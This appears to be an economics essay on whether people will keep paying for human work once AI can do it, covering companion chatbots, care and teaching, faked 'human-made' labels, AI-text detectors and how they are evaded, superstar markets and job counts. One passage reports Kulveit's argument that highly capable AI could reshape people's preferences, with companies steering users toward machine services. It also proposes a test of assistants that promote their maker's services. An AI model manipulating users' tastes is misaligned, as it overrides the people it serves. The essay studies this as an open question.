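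The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, as an ideal supportive friend. It expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and it improved students' moods. But students were more likely to return the kindness when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people feel they matter when they can support someone else, and a chatbot never needs their support.

This is good news for human company but not for human employment. The students who made their partners less lonely were strangers, not professional companions, and their partners paid them nothing. Like people who play chess with each other online, they met a demand that only people could meet without creating any jobs. A university could reduce loneliness by introducing its students to each other.

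The result may not apply to people with few chances to meet anyone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly. A widow who can't leave home may have no stranger to text, so her choice may be between a machine, a paid visitor and nobody.

Longer use of AI companions has so far had small effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reports 183 participants. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the app.

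*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time this way had lower well-being. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. The resulting difference in well-being was only about 0.02 standard deviations.

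The study can't show that the chatbots caused even this. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, and people may turn to a chatbot because they see few friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and a quarter of those had stopped using the site.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 national survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The survey figures don't measure how many preferred it to a friend. Among the Character.AI users who were still using chatbots after a year, about 42% described theirs as a supportive companion, but fewer than 4% as a romantic or intimate partner.

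### Why being chosen matters

Friendship and love differ from therapy because nobody sells them. Part of the pleasure of an evening with a friend is that they could have spent it with someone else and preferred to spend it with you. A companion app doesn't make that choice. Even if its maker programmed it to turn users down now and then, the maker would be deciding both when it refused and when it accepted. An AI with its own interests and real freedom to leave might be different.

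Better conversation from AI would not remove this difference. Someone may enjoy talking to an AI more than to their husband and still want to be married, because they want a particular person to have chosen them and to keep choosing them. For people who feel this way, AI is no substitute for a partner, but it could still take up so much of their time that they never look for one.

Payment weakens the value of being chosen even between two people. An old man who hires a companion for the afternoon gets someone who is free to quit but wouldn't have come without the money. Paid care can still include some real choice, as when a nurse stays after her shift to finish a conversation. But the man can't buy that choice, because paying her for the extra half hour would make it part of the job.

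People will probably go on wanting one another because they value being chosen, but that is a poor reason to expect them to pay for it. Li's point about giving support also applies poorly to paid care, since patients are not supposed to look after their therapists.

Full automation might move care out of the paid economy. A woman who no longer has a job has time to look after her father, and he may prefer her to even a very kind professional. The professional would then lose the work to his daughter rather than to a machine.

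### Teachers, nurses and childcare workers

Teachers explain fractions, mark homework, stop fights and notice when a child has gone quiet, and schools keep children safe while their parents work. The test from chess suggests that little protects the explaining from automation, because no parent would call it cheating if a teacher borrowed a clearer explanation from a machine, and a family that hires a tutor before an exam mostly wants a better grade.

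Other parts of teaching depend more on who does them. A bored twelve-year-old may work for a teacher whose good opinion she wants, and ignore a program that explains the same thing better. Better test scores from AI tutors would therefore only partly show whether AI can replace teachers, particularly if the pupils were already keen to learn. Schools could test this by giving every class the same AI tutor and varying how much time a teacher spends with each class. If pupils who spent less time with a teacher learned as much, behaved as well and were as happy, parents would have little reason to pay for more.

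In childcare and nursing, the person receiving care often doesn't choose it. Parents choose for a toddler, and adult children may choose for a mother with dementia, who might not know whether a voice is human. Demand for human carers will then depend on what relatives believe the person needs or deserves. Many parents probably think a small child should grow up among people, and they could keep thinking so even if robots became very good at childcare. But they could also look after the child themselves instead of paying a stranger.

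The evidence therefore supports different answers for different services:

| Service | Can AI take the human's place? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic messages from strangers | Often | People rate AI's messages as highly or higher, even when they know the source |
| Written feedback in an online therapy course | Probably | Patients improved by similar amounts, though the trial was small |
| Private sessions with an experienced therapist | Undecided | The trials made no such comparison |
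| Daily contact for lonely students | Not so far | Only another student reduced loneliness |
| Friendship and love | Not for people who want someone to choose them freely | AI companions have no real freedom to refuse |
| Explaining schoolwork | Probably, for keen pupils | Families mainly want the result |
| Motivating pupils, raising small children, nursing | Undecided | Much depends on relationships that last for years, and on what families believe |

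Care homes could provide some of the missing evidence once robots can wash, lift and feed residents safely. One home could then employ fewer staff and charge families less, while another could keep the same staff and have them spend the freed time talking to residents. If families could choose between the two, and many still paid more for the second after several years, they would be paying for human company itself.

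## Whether human origin can be faked and the taste for it can fade

A family that pays a care home extra for human company can see who is in the room, but a reader who pays extra for a novel because a person wrote it has to take the seller's word. Demand for human work could shrink if sellers pass off so much machine work as human that buyers stop paying extra for the claim. It could also shrink if buyers stop caring who did the work.

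### When honest sellers leave the market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden differences in quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who stop selling. The average car for sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

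The same could happen to human-made pictures. Suppose buyers would pay $60 for a picture by a person and $20 for one by a machine, but can't tell which is which. If a fraction $h$ of the pictures on sale as human-made are genuine, buyers will pay about

$$\text{price} = 20 + 40h$$

A hundred artists each have one picture to sell. Fifty want at least $35, and the other fifty want at least $50. Fakes cost almost nothing to produce.

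| Fakes on sale | Price with all 100 artists | Price after the $50 artists leave | Price after the $35 artists leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | They stay | They stay |
| 20 | $53.33 | They stay | They stay |
| 50 | $46.67 | $40 | They stay |
| 100 | $40 | $33.33 | $20 |

With 100 fakes, the opening price of $40 is enough for the cheaper artists but too low for the others, who leave. Only a third of the remaining pictures are then genuine, so the price falls to $33.33 and the cheaper artists leave too. No genuine pictures are sold, even though buyers would still pay $60 for one they knew was genuine and every artist would accept less.

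A seller who can charge $60 instead of $20 by falsely claiming that a good is human-made gains $40, the human premium. Lying is therefore most profitable for goods with a large premium, which are the goods the argument from human demand relies on. It earns little for stock images or short computer games, where the premium seems to be close to zero.

### How well people can tell

Most people do little better than guess when they try to recognize AI content. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could recognize it better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people could.

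People did best with voices. All three estimates for voices were clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. For images, success depended on the generator. In one study, participants recognized 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from the FLUX.1-dev model.

These counts slightly understate how well people detect AI work. Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, so a study with only two judges could hardly ever count as beating chance. In one such study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy program spotted 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements.

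Suspicion also helps people tell humans from AI. In a small study that Ramos includes, women who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, while women who, like most shoppers, got no warning were right 52% of the time.

Experience with AI seems to help people recognize its writing more than training does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious Amazon reviews, cites research in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but also evidence that people who use AI for writing every day are good at recognizing it. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes five such people whose majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Publishers could hire people like this, as auction houses hire experts to examine paintings, though those five were tested on writing from models that are now old.

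In Deezer's blind music test, 97% of listeners failed, but O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that misjudging any one of three tracks counted as failure, even if the listener got the other two right. Still, random guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5%, and only 3% of listeners passed, so the songs seem to have misled people rather than merely left them unsure.

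### What software can catch

Software is much better than most people at recognizing AI text, as long as nobody tries to fool it. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of passages that an AI had written from a short prompt. When the AI had imitated a particular author's style, they missed between 10% and 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch and imitations of fiction the easiest.

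AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI.

If a picture detector as good as the ones in Epoch AI's test caught 82 of the 100 fakes in the example, buyers would pay about $54 and every artist would stay. But sellers can also buy software that disguises AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite 642 research abstracts, then disguised the results with a tool called Undetectable AI. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the disguised texts. If 96 of the 100 fake pictures went undetected, all the artists would leave, just as they would without a detector.

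Detectors may eventually recognize machine-written text that has been reworded to evade them, and the rewording may also make the text worse. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts still made sense. A novelist who wants good reviews has more to lose from clumsy rewording than a student who only wants to pass.

Work that is partly AI-made is harder to judge, even for an honest seller. When the AI only polished an existing abstract, the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a different test, in which two other detectors caught over 90% of text that came straight from an AI but at most 31% of human text that an AI had rewritten. Some detectors have a "mixed" verdict for such text, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when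 the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

AI-text detectors examine wording, so they can't establish whose ideas a text contains. A reader who pays for an author's imagination may not mind if software corrected the grammar, but may mind very much if software invented the plot and the author typed it up.

### Fakes and accusations

Some sellers have already profited because buyers didn't know they were using AI. The Velvet Sundown, a band on Spotify, attracted a million monthly listeners in 2025 before revealing that it was synthetic, according to DW. The novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, or about one every two days, under 21 pen names. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that she advises other authors not to disclose that they use AI.

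Contracts that prohibit generative AI don't reliably keep it out of published work. The publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after finding that the art involved generative AI, although Tor's contracts with both the author and the artist prohibited it. Two artists had flagged the cover on Instagram, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026).

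Other cases remain uncertain even after an investigation. In October 2026 the Canadian publisher Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien, whose novel about migration had been a contender for the Goncourt, France's top book prize. Pangram had put the probability that the book contained AI text at 100%, and an outside analyst then found traces of AI tags in the data attached to some drafts. Orélien denies using AI and says he finished a first draft in 2019. Boréal says it will probably never know how much AI contributed, according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026).

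Suspicion can also ruin a sale without proof. First-time novelist Jerry Falade lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI, but did not say that a machine had written the book. Falade says he wrote it himself and has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages to support this. Another accused novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, says she has drafts and handwritten notes, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

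If such disputes become common, honest authors will have to document their work as they go and accept some risk of a false accusation. In the pictures example, this would raise the lowest price artists would accept, so it would take fewer fakes to drive them out of the market.

### What would count as proof

Sellers can support a claim of human origin in several ways, each of which proves something different:

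| Remedy | What it proves | How to cheat | Partly AI-made work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of human authorship | An identifiable person has made a legally binding promise | Lie, and hope nobody finds out | The certifier has to draw a line, which it usually can't check |
| Signed record of how a file came about | A certain device or program recorded these steps, and nobody has altered the record since | Copy an AI's work by hand or by camera | Shows AI tools used inside the program, but not outside it |
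| Disclosure rule | Only that the seller admits to using AI, if they do | Say nothing | Depends on how much AI use the rule covers |
| Selling in person | A person is providing the service now | Perform or recite an AI's work | Shows who delivers the work, not who composed it |

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, runs a certificate called Human Authored. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors must verify their identity and sign an agreement that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI text. They may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite whole sentences. Using AI to develop characters and plot violates the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no AI text.

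The Guild doesn't examine the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test. It relies on the threat of damages, and compares its agreement to the promises authors already make to publishers. How well the threat works depends on how often cheats get caught. With a 5% chance of discovery, an author who could gain $20,000 by lying would come out ahead on average if the penalty were less than $400,000.

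The Guild's other rules may do more against large-scale fraud. It limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, which would hinder somebody producing a novel every two days. It could also run a good detector on a random sample of books and ask for drafts of any it flagged. The detectors in Epoch AI's test seem accurate enough to start an inquiry, though not to settle it.

Signed records work best for photographs. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, and editing software can add its edits to the record. But someone could photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the signature would still be valid. Similarly, a writer could retype an AI-generated novel into a program that records every keystroke.

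Ordinary drafts are weaker evidence of human authorship, because an AI can produce convincing drafts and notes as easily as a finished book. Their value depends largely on who has kept them. A copy that an editor received in 2019 would be very good evidence that no chatbot wrote that version, since ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. It wouldn't show who or what wrote later revisions, and a book started today has no drafts from before ChatGPT.

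Disclosure rules mostly bind honest people. Amazon requires authors who use its self-publishing service to tell it about AI content, but it can't easily catch those who don't. Readers rate writing lower even when they learn that an AI only helped with it, so an author who used AI for one chapter has a reason not to disclose it. A rule that only honest sellers follow could make things worse, because buyers may assume that anything without an AI label was made by a human.

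Deezer labels AI tracks using its own detector, so it doesn't have to trust the people who upload them. In the company's 2025 survey, 80% of respondents wanted such labels. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so its accuracy claims need independent testing.

Selling in person is the strongest protection against faking, because a concert audience can see the violinist and a patient can see the nurse. A singer might perform songs that an AI wrote, or a therapist might repeat an AI's suggestions from an earpiece, but the buyer would still get the human presence. A video call offers much less assurance, and physical presence would stop being proof if robots came to look exactly like people.

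Deception is a serious threat to human writers, illustrators and recording artists because they sell files to strangers. It is a much smaller threat to teaching, nursing and hospitality, which make up most of the relational sector.

### Whether people will stop caring

Even perfect proof of human origin has no value if nobody wants human work. Susskind doubts that many people insist on a human regardless of quality. Economists call such a preference lexicographic, because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. A patient with this preference would choose a human doctor who missed half of all cancers over a machine that missed none. Most patients would probably switch to the machine once it was accurate enough, even if they liked human doctors as much as ever.

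Susskind also suggests that people may come to prefer machine work for its own sake. In 1979 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program would have to live in the world and feel joy, grief and loneliness before it could compose great music. Susskind, by contrast, imagines listeners who value a machine's music because it draws on the experience of all humanity, which no single composer could know.

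There is little sign yet that people are losing their taste for human work. According to DW, a record label signed the virtual singer Xania Monet for $3 million, which suggests that it expects listeners to accept such singers, though not necessarily to prefer them to human ones.

### Whether machines could change what people want

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a more radical argument in February 2026. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how people will satisfy them. Kulveit thinks this may be a mistake if AI becomes far more capable than people. Kulveit compares people's position in that case to a five-year-old's.

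A very capable AI might influence adults as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes through pressure or trickery, but often just by pointing out a consequence or letting her try something new. She also absorbs much of their culture, including their religion and feelings about their country, without deciding to. Because her parents understand the world so much better than she does, she can't easily tell whether a change is in her interest.

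Kulveit was criticizing economic modeling in general, but the argument applies directly to the taste for human work. Imas and Trammell both reason about what people with roughly today's tastes would buy if they were richer. If AI systems can alter those tastes, the companies that control the systems will have a reason to make people like machine services more.

The analogy shows that such influence is possible, but not whether it would weaken or strengthen people's taste for human company and services. Many parents send their children out to play with others, and an AI that cared about its users might likewise encourage them to see friends. Restaurants and musicians could also use AI to promote human service. Much would depend on who controlled the most persuasive systems, and on competition between them.

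Kulveit suggests that adults might need strong legal protection against interference with their minds, as children do now, but warns that a society with such laws could no longer assume that people's choices show what is good for them. One reader replied that many countries already restrict addictive products and remain broadly liberal.

### Reasons the taste might last

People's desire for one another's company may be too deep to fade. Infants depend on other people to survive, and adults in every society want friendship and approval. It also supports this view that chess players still want human opponents and that lonely students in the trial gained more from a stranger than from a chatbot.

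But something new can satisfy a deep taste. People probably evolved to like sweetness because it led them to ripe fruit, and now candy satisfies the same taste. AI companions might similarly meet much of the desire for company. Tastes for human-made objects seem even easier to shift, since few people need their chairs to come from a carpenter.

Scarcity could strengthen the preference for human work, as it did for Veblen's candlelit dinners. This seems plausible for handmade furniture or a human receptionist, but less so for companionship in general, because full automation would give people more free time to keep each other company.

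### What trend data could decide

The trends so far are too short to settle much. AI tracks rose from about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in late 2025 to between 1 and 3% a year later. Over the same period, Deezer raised its estimate of the fraudulent share of these streams from up to 70% to up to 85%. If both upper estimates were right, genuine listening to AI tracks went from about 0.15% of all streams to between 0.15 and 0.45%. AI uploads also grew from 50,000 to nearly 90,000 a day, so any increase in listening may partly reflect the larger supply.

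Comparing age groups at one moment can mislead too. Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, but teenagers try many things they later give up. Suppose today's 20-year-olds would pay 10% more for a human music teacher than for an equally good machine, and today's 50-year-olds would pay 20% more. If the 20-year-olds will pay 20% more when they reach 50, people come to value human teachers more as they age, and demand is stable. If they still pay only 10% more, and the next generation pays 5%, the taste is fading.

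Researchers would therefore need to follow several generations for decades and record what they buy when human and machine versions are both on sale with reliable labels. The two versions would have to be equally good in blind tests every year. Otherwise, people might shift toward machines because the machines had improved, as Susskind expects, rather than because they cared less about having a human.

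Kulveit's argument needs a different test. An AI company could randomly give some users an assistant that stays neutral about human services and others an assistant that recommends the company's own services. Suppose that several years later the second group was spending less than the first on teachers, concerts and restaurants, and continued to do so after switching to the neutral assistant. The recommendations would then probably have changed what people wanted, not just what they bought.

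## Who would earn the money

Even if buyers keep wanting human work and can trust the "human-made" label, most of their money may go to a few people. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of listeners, whereas a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Economists call the singer's trade a superstar market. Because one seller can serve many buyers, small differences in talent or fame bring very large differences in earnings.

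### Why a small lead in talent can pay so much

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained such markets in 1981. According to *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), his theory requires performers of unequal talent, a cheap way to reproduce their work, and buyers who think a lesser talent is a poor substitute. *The Economics of the International Live Music Business* (Krueger, 2018) gives the example of heart surgery, where a patient would pay much more for the best surgeon than for the second best.

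Suppose a town has 200 listeners, each willing to pay up to $12 to hear Ana sing and $10 to hear Ben. Each singer has a hall with 100 seats. Both halls fill, and Ana earns 20% more than Ben because listeners will pay 20% more to hear her.

Then both start selling recordings, which cost nothing to copy. Ben would rather sell cheaply than lose everyone, so he cuts his price almost to zero. Ana can now charge just under $2, because listeners would pay $2 more for her recordings than for his, but at that price all of them choose her.

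| | Ana earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two halls, 200 listeners | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| Recordings, 200 listeners | $400 | Nothing |
| Recordings, 10,000 listeners | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Recordings, 1 million listeners | $2 million | Nothing |

In the small town, recording makes even Ana poorer. She gets rich only when the audience grows, because she earns her $2 lead from each listener. Real listeners have different tastes, so Ben would keep some, but he would still lose most of his income to someone only slightly better.

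The economist Felix Koenig used early American television to test Rosen's theory. Stations at first filmed many shows live and locally, so a comedian who had played to one theater could reach a whole city. Koenig compared places with a station to places that did not yet have one. According to the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), television doubled the share of entertainers who were among the top 1% of American earners. It also cut the number of entertainment jobs by about 13%, with the heaviest losses in the middle of the pay range.

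### Fame without greater talent

Under Rosen's theory, if Ben sang exactly as well as Ana, competition would push her price down to almost nothing too, so a star with equally talented rivals should be poor. Adler thinks many real stars do have such rivals, and explains the stars' wealth differently.

People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn by talking to friends and reading the news. Both are easier when the performer is already popular, so an early lead, which may be pure luck, attracts more listeners and keeps growing. If listeners would pay $2 extra to follow the singer their friends follow, and that singer is Ana, she can charge nearly $2 and keep them even if Ben gives his recordings away.

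In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much people follow one another's choices. They let 14,341 participants listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest each joined one of eight separate groups and could also see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

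Downloads were more unequal in all eight groups than among people who chose alone, and more unequal still when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The groups also picked different hits. Songs that people liked when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the popularity figures, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

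AI could make performers more equal in talent without making their incomes more equal. If every singer had an equally good AI songwriter, the gap in quality that Rosen described would shrink, but listeners would still want to hear whoever their friends were listening to.

### What performers and writers earn

Concert income is already very concentrated. Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 60% of concert revenue worldwide in 2017, up from 40% in 1987. Econlib (2007) quotes an earlier estimate by Krueger and Marie Connolly that the share rose from 26% in 1982 to 56% in 2003, and suggests that these figures may leave out small acts.

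Counting more small acts would probably raise the top 1%'s share of revenue. If a database grew from 1,000 acts to 10,000 by adding bar bands, its top 1% would grow from 10 acts to 100, while total revenue would hardly change. This may explain some of the measured rise, since Krueger's database covered more concerts over time. Concentration has been steady more recently. Pollstar's *Deep Data Cuts* reports that the 100 biggest tours took 57% of the revenue of the top 1,500 in both 2023 and 2024.

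Stars don't keep all of this money. In 2017, touring costs and fees made up 20% of American music revenue, and performers' concert earnings made up 13%. A stadium tour also pays drivers, stagehands and lighting crews, though machines could do much of their work without disappointing the audience.

Streaming is also extremely concentrated. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counted 253 million tracks. The 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams each accounted for 49.4% of listening, and about 12,000 tracks with more than 50 million each must have added at least another 18%. So roughly 0.2% of tracks received at least two thirds of all streams, while 88% had 1,000 streams or fewer. Spotify pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026).

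Many of those tracks come from hobbyists or AI, which makes the market look harsher than it is for people trying to earn a living. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) reports Spotify's estimate that about 250,000 of its 13 million uploaders are professionals or hope to be. Only 1,540 artists, equal to 0.6% of that group, generated more than $1 million each in 2025. Their music must have accounted for about a quarter or more of the $11 billion in royalties Spotify paid out.

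The 100,000th-highest-earning artist generated about $7,300 on Spotify (Spotify, 2026), so the median professional or aspiring artist generated less. Labels and bandmates take their shares of this sum, but artists also earn money from other services and record sales. Spotify accounts for only about 30% of recorded music revenue.

Musicians report similarly modest incomes in surveys. In a 2018 survey of 1,227 American musicians that Krueger presented, the median income from performing, among those who had any, was $4,000 to $10,000 a year, depending on genre. Most of the sample came from clients of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in difficulty, so the typical musician may do better. British musicians earned an average of £20,700 from music, but nearly half earned less than £14,000, according to Help Musicians' *First ever Musicians’ Census provides unparalleled insight*. More than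 half needed income from outside the industry.

The hourly pay of employed musicians looks much better, with a median of $42.45 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The average for all American jobs in May 2025 was $69,770 a year, or about $33.50 an hour for full-time work, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). But many musicians can't find 40 paid hours a week, and ten hours a week at $42.45 comes to about $22,000 a year.

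Books follow the same pattern. Evidence in a 2022 antitrust trial showed only 35% of Penguin Random House's books made a profit, and 4% of those earned 60% of the profits. In an Authors Guild survey, full-time American authors earned a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022, or $20,000 including related work such as teaching and speaking.

Chess prizes depend on rank, so a player who finishes half a point ahead can earn much more than the runner-up. Few grandmasters make their living mainly from playing.

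### Work that serves a few people at a time

Forethought names haircuts, nursing and teaching as services that have continued to need a lot of labor. Each provider can serve only a few customers, so demand supports many providers, and their pay is much more equal than in work where one person can serve millions. An American nurse near the 90th percentile of pay in the profession earns about twice as much as one near the 10th.

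Equal pay can still be low pay. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2024 show a wide range between occupations:

| Occupation, United States | Median annual pay |
|---|---|
| Childcare workers | About $32,000 |
| Home health and personal care aides | About $35,000 |
| Hairdressers | About $35,000 |
| All workers | About $49,500 |
| Elementary school teachers | About $62,000 |
| Registered nurses | About $94,000 |

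Childcare workers' pay is limited partly because each worker can look after only a few children at once, whereas a singer can earn more by finding more listeners. Suppose a childcare worker looks after four toddlers and each family pays $300 a week. That brings in $62,400 a year. If half goes on rent, insurance, food and management, $31,200 remains for the worker. Doubling the worker's pay would mean charging each family $450 a week, unless the other costs fell.

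Childcare and home care require little formal training, so many people can do them. Governments pay for much of the care of old and disabled people and often keep the rates down. Carers who are fond of the people they look after may be reluctant to strike or leave, and employers may undervalue work that women have long done at home for nothing.

Lack of training can't fully explain why care work pays poorly. Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre found in *Wages of Virtue* (2002) that care workers earned less than other workers with similar education and experience. Men in these jobs also earned less, but the penalty affected more women because more women did care work.

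Full automation could raise or lower care wages. If machines made buildings, food and paperwork almost free, the childcare worker could keep nearly all of the $62,400 without charging families more. If people had nearly enough of everything machines make, as in Trammell's example, they might also bid up the price of any hour of human time.

But many people who had lost other jobs would be looking for care work. One reader of Imas's essay predicted that the supply of human services would far outpace demand, which would hold wages down, as happened with the handloom weavers. Nurses earn far more than home care aides largely because their skills take years to learn. If machines took over the technical work and patients wanted a nurse only for company, many more people could do the job, and nurses' pay could fall toward that of aides even if patients valued them as much as ever.

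AI could also let a few stars earn most of the money in some of these jobs. A therapist who only had to check an AI's messages could look after perhaps ten times as many patients. If patients could choose among such therapists, most might go to the best known.

### Total pay and typical pay

Trammell points out in an essay for Forethought that the earnings of a few top entertainers could keep the labor share well above zero while everyone else's wages shrank indefinitely as a fraction of national income.

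Suppose national income grows tenfold while the labor share falls from 60% to 20%. Suppose also that the top 1% of workers go from earning 10% of all pay to earning 60%, as they do in concerts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Total pay | $60 billion | $200 billion |
| Pay of the top 1% | $6 billion | $120 billion |
| Pay of the other 99% | $54 billion | $80 billion |
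| The other 99%'s share of national income | 54% | 8% |

99% of workers would be sharing 8% of national income, even though a labor share of 20% would suggest that human work still mattered a good deal. Their pay would still have risen by 48%, but it would have fallen by about a quarter if national income had grown only fivefold.

An economy where all human work paid as unequally as concerts would be an extreme case. If most spending on human work went to jobs such as teaching, care and hospitality, as Imas expects, ordinary workers would receive most of the labor share, whatever its size. Inequality therefore depends heavily on whether people spend on stars or on personal service.

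### Whether small audiences can support many people

Some writers expect the internet to let many more performers make a living from small audiences. Kevin Kelly argued in 2008 that an artist needs only 1,000 true fans who each spend $100 a year, or $100,000 a year in total.

Spotify's figures offer some support. The 100,000th-highest-earning artist generated about $350 in 2015 and about 20 times that in 2025, and more than 80% of the artists who generated over $1 million never had a song in the service's daily global top 50. But Spotify was much smaller in 2015, so much of this growth reflects listeners moving to the service. Many of the artists who generated over $1 million also have large audiences, since reaching that amount takes 1% of the streams of 1% of listeners.

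Kelly's model works for some artists but can't employ most people. If a town has 1,000 adults and each is a true fan of five artists, spending $100 a year on each artist, the town can support five artists, or 0.5% of its adults. To support 100 artists, every adult would have to be a true fan of 100 artists and spend $10,000 a year, and few people have time for that many.

Local performers have a different advantage, because a star can't play at every wedding. Churches employ many American musicians for a similar reason, as each congregation wants music in its own building. But local musicians also compete with stars for audiences. GEMA's *Concerts in Germany* (2025) reports 70 million concert visits in Germany in 2024, more than in 2019, though there were slightly fewer concerts than before the pandemic. The average audience had therefore grown. DW reports that big names still fill stadiums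 easily while other concerts struggle.

In the United States, revenue per show grew by 22.9% in 2024 for tours ranked 801 to 1,500, faster than for those ranked 101 to 800. This benefits mid-sized acts, but even the 1,500th-biggest tour is far more successful than a typical local band.

Personal service can support many more people without taking up as much of each customer's attention. If each adult in the town spent the same $10,000 a year on two teachers or trainers, each with 20 clients paying $5,000, the town could support 100 of them. Each adult would deal with two providers instead of following a hundred performers, but would need to be able to afford $10,000 a year.

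## How large the niche could be

Published figures for human-intrinsic work in the United States range from less than 1% of the economy to nearly a third of all jobs, mostly because writers count different things.

Trammell's essay for Forethought uses the narrowest measure. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Mining, by comparison, makes up 1.2%. Trammell argues that either human performance or natural resources could in principle come to dominate the economy, but both are far from doing so.

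Imas counts education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about three in ten workers. If these workers all earned average pay, they would receive about 15% of national income, some 25 times Trammell's figure for wages. The real gap is probably smaller, because many carers and waiters earn less than average.

Trammell's sector is mostly work in which customers pay for the performer, though it also includes casino and gym staff and leaves out film studios. Imas counts a whole job as relational if it has some human element, so a nurse who spends half of each shift on records and medication counts the same as one who spends all of it talking to patients. Neither figure measures how much of the work people would still pay humans to do if machines could do it for less.

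The occupations Ozimek lists in the EIG essay fall in between. Besides waiters, cashiers, musicians and travel agents, they include 4.2 million retail sales workers, 1.6 million sales representatives, more than half a million insurance agents and 56,800 sales engineers. In all, the occupations account for nearly 12 million people, or about 7% of American workers. But most of these workers sell things, and shoppers already buy a great deal online without their help.

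### Which jobs people would refuse to automate

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated ten occupations, first for today's AI and then for an imagined AI that outperformed people at the core tasks and cost much less.

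Most people supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% of them with better and cheaper AI. Another 12% stayed off limits because people thought it wrong to use AI in them at all. On a scale from 1 to 7, the moral repugnance of using AI was 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 5.52 for athletes, compared with 2.17 for file clerks, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

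These percentages are shares of occupations, not of employment. Cashiers and marriage therapists each count as one occupation, though there are 3.2 million cashiers and far fewer therapists. About 25 people rated each occupation, so the individual scores are rough.

The 58% may overstate how much work would disappear. If 55% of people support automating a job, the other 45% might still pay for a human to do it. The survey could also overstate how much work would survive, because respondents were asked what AI should do, not what they would buy. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes one of the survey's statements, that the job "should remain off-limits to machines". A parent might agree with that about childcare and still choose a robot at a tenth of the price.

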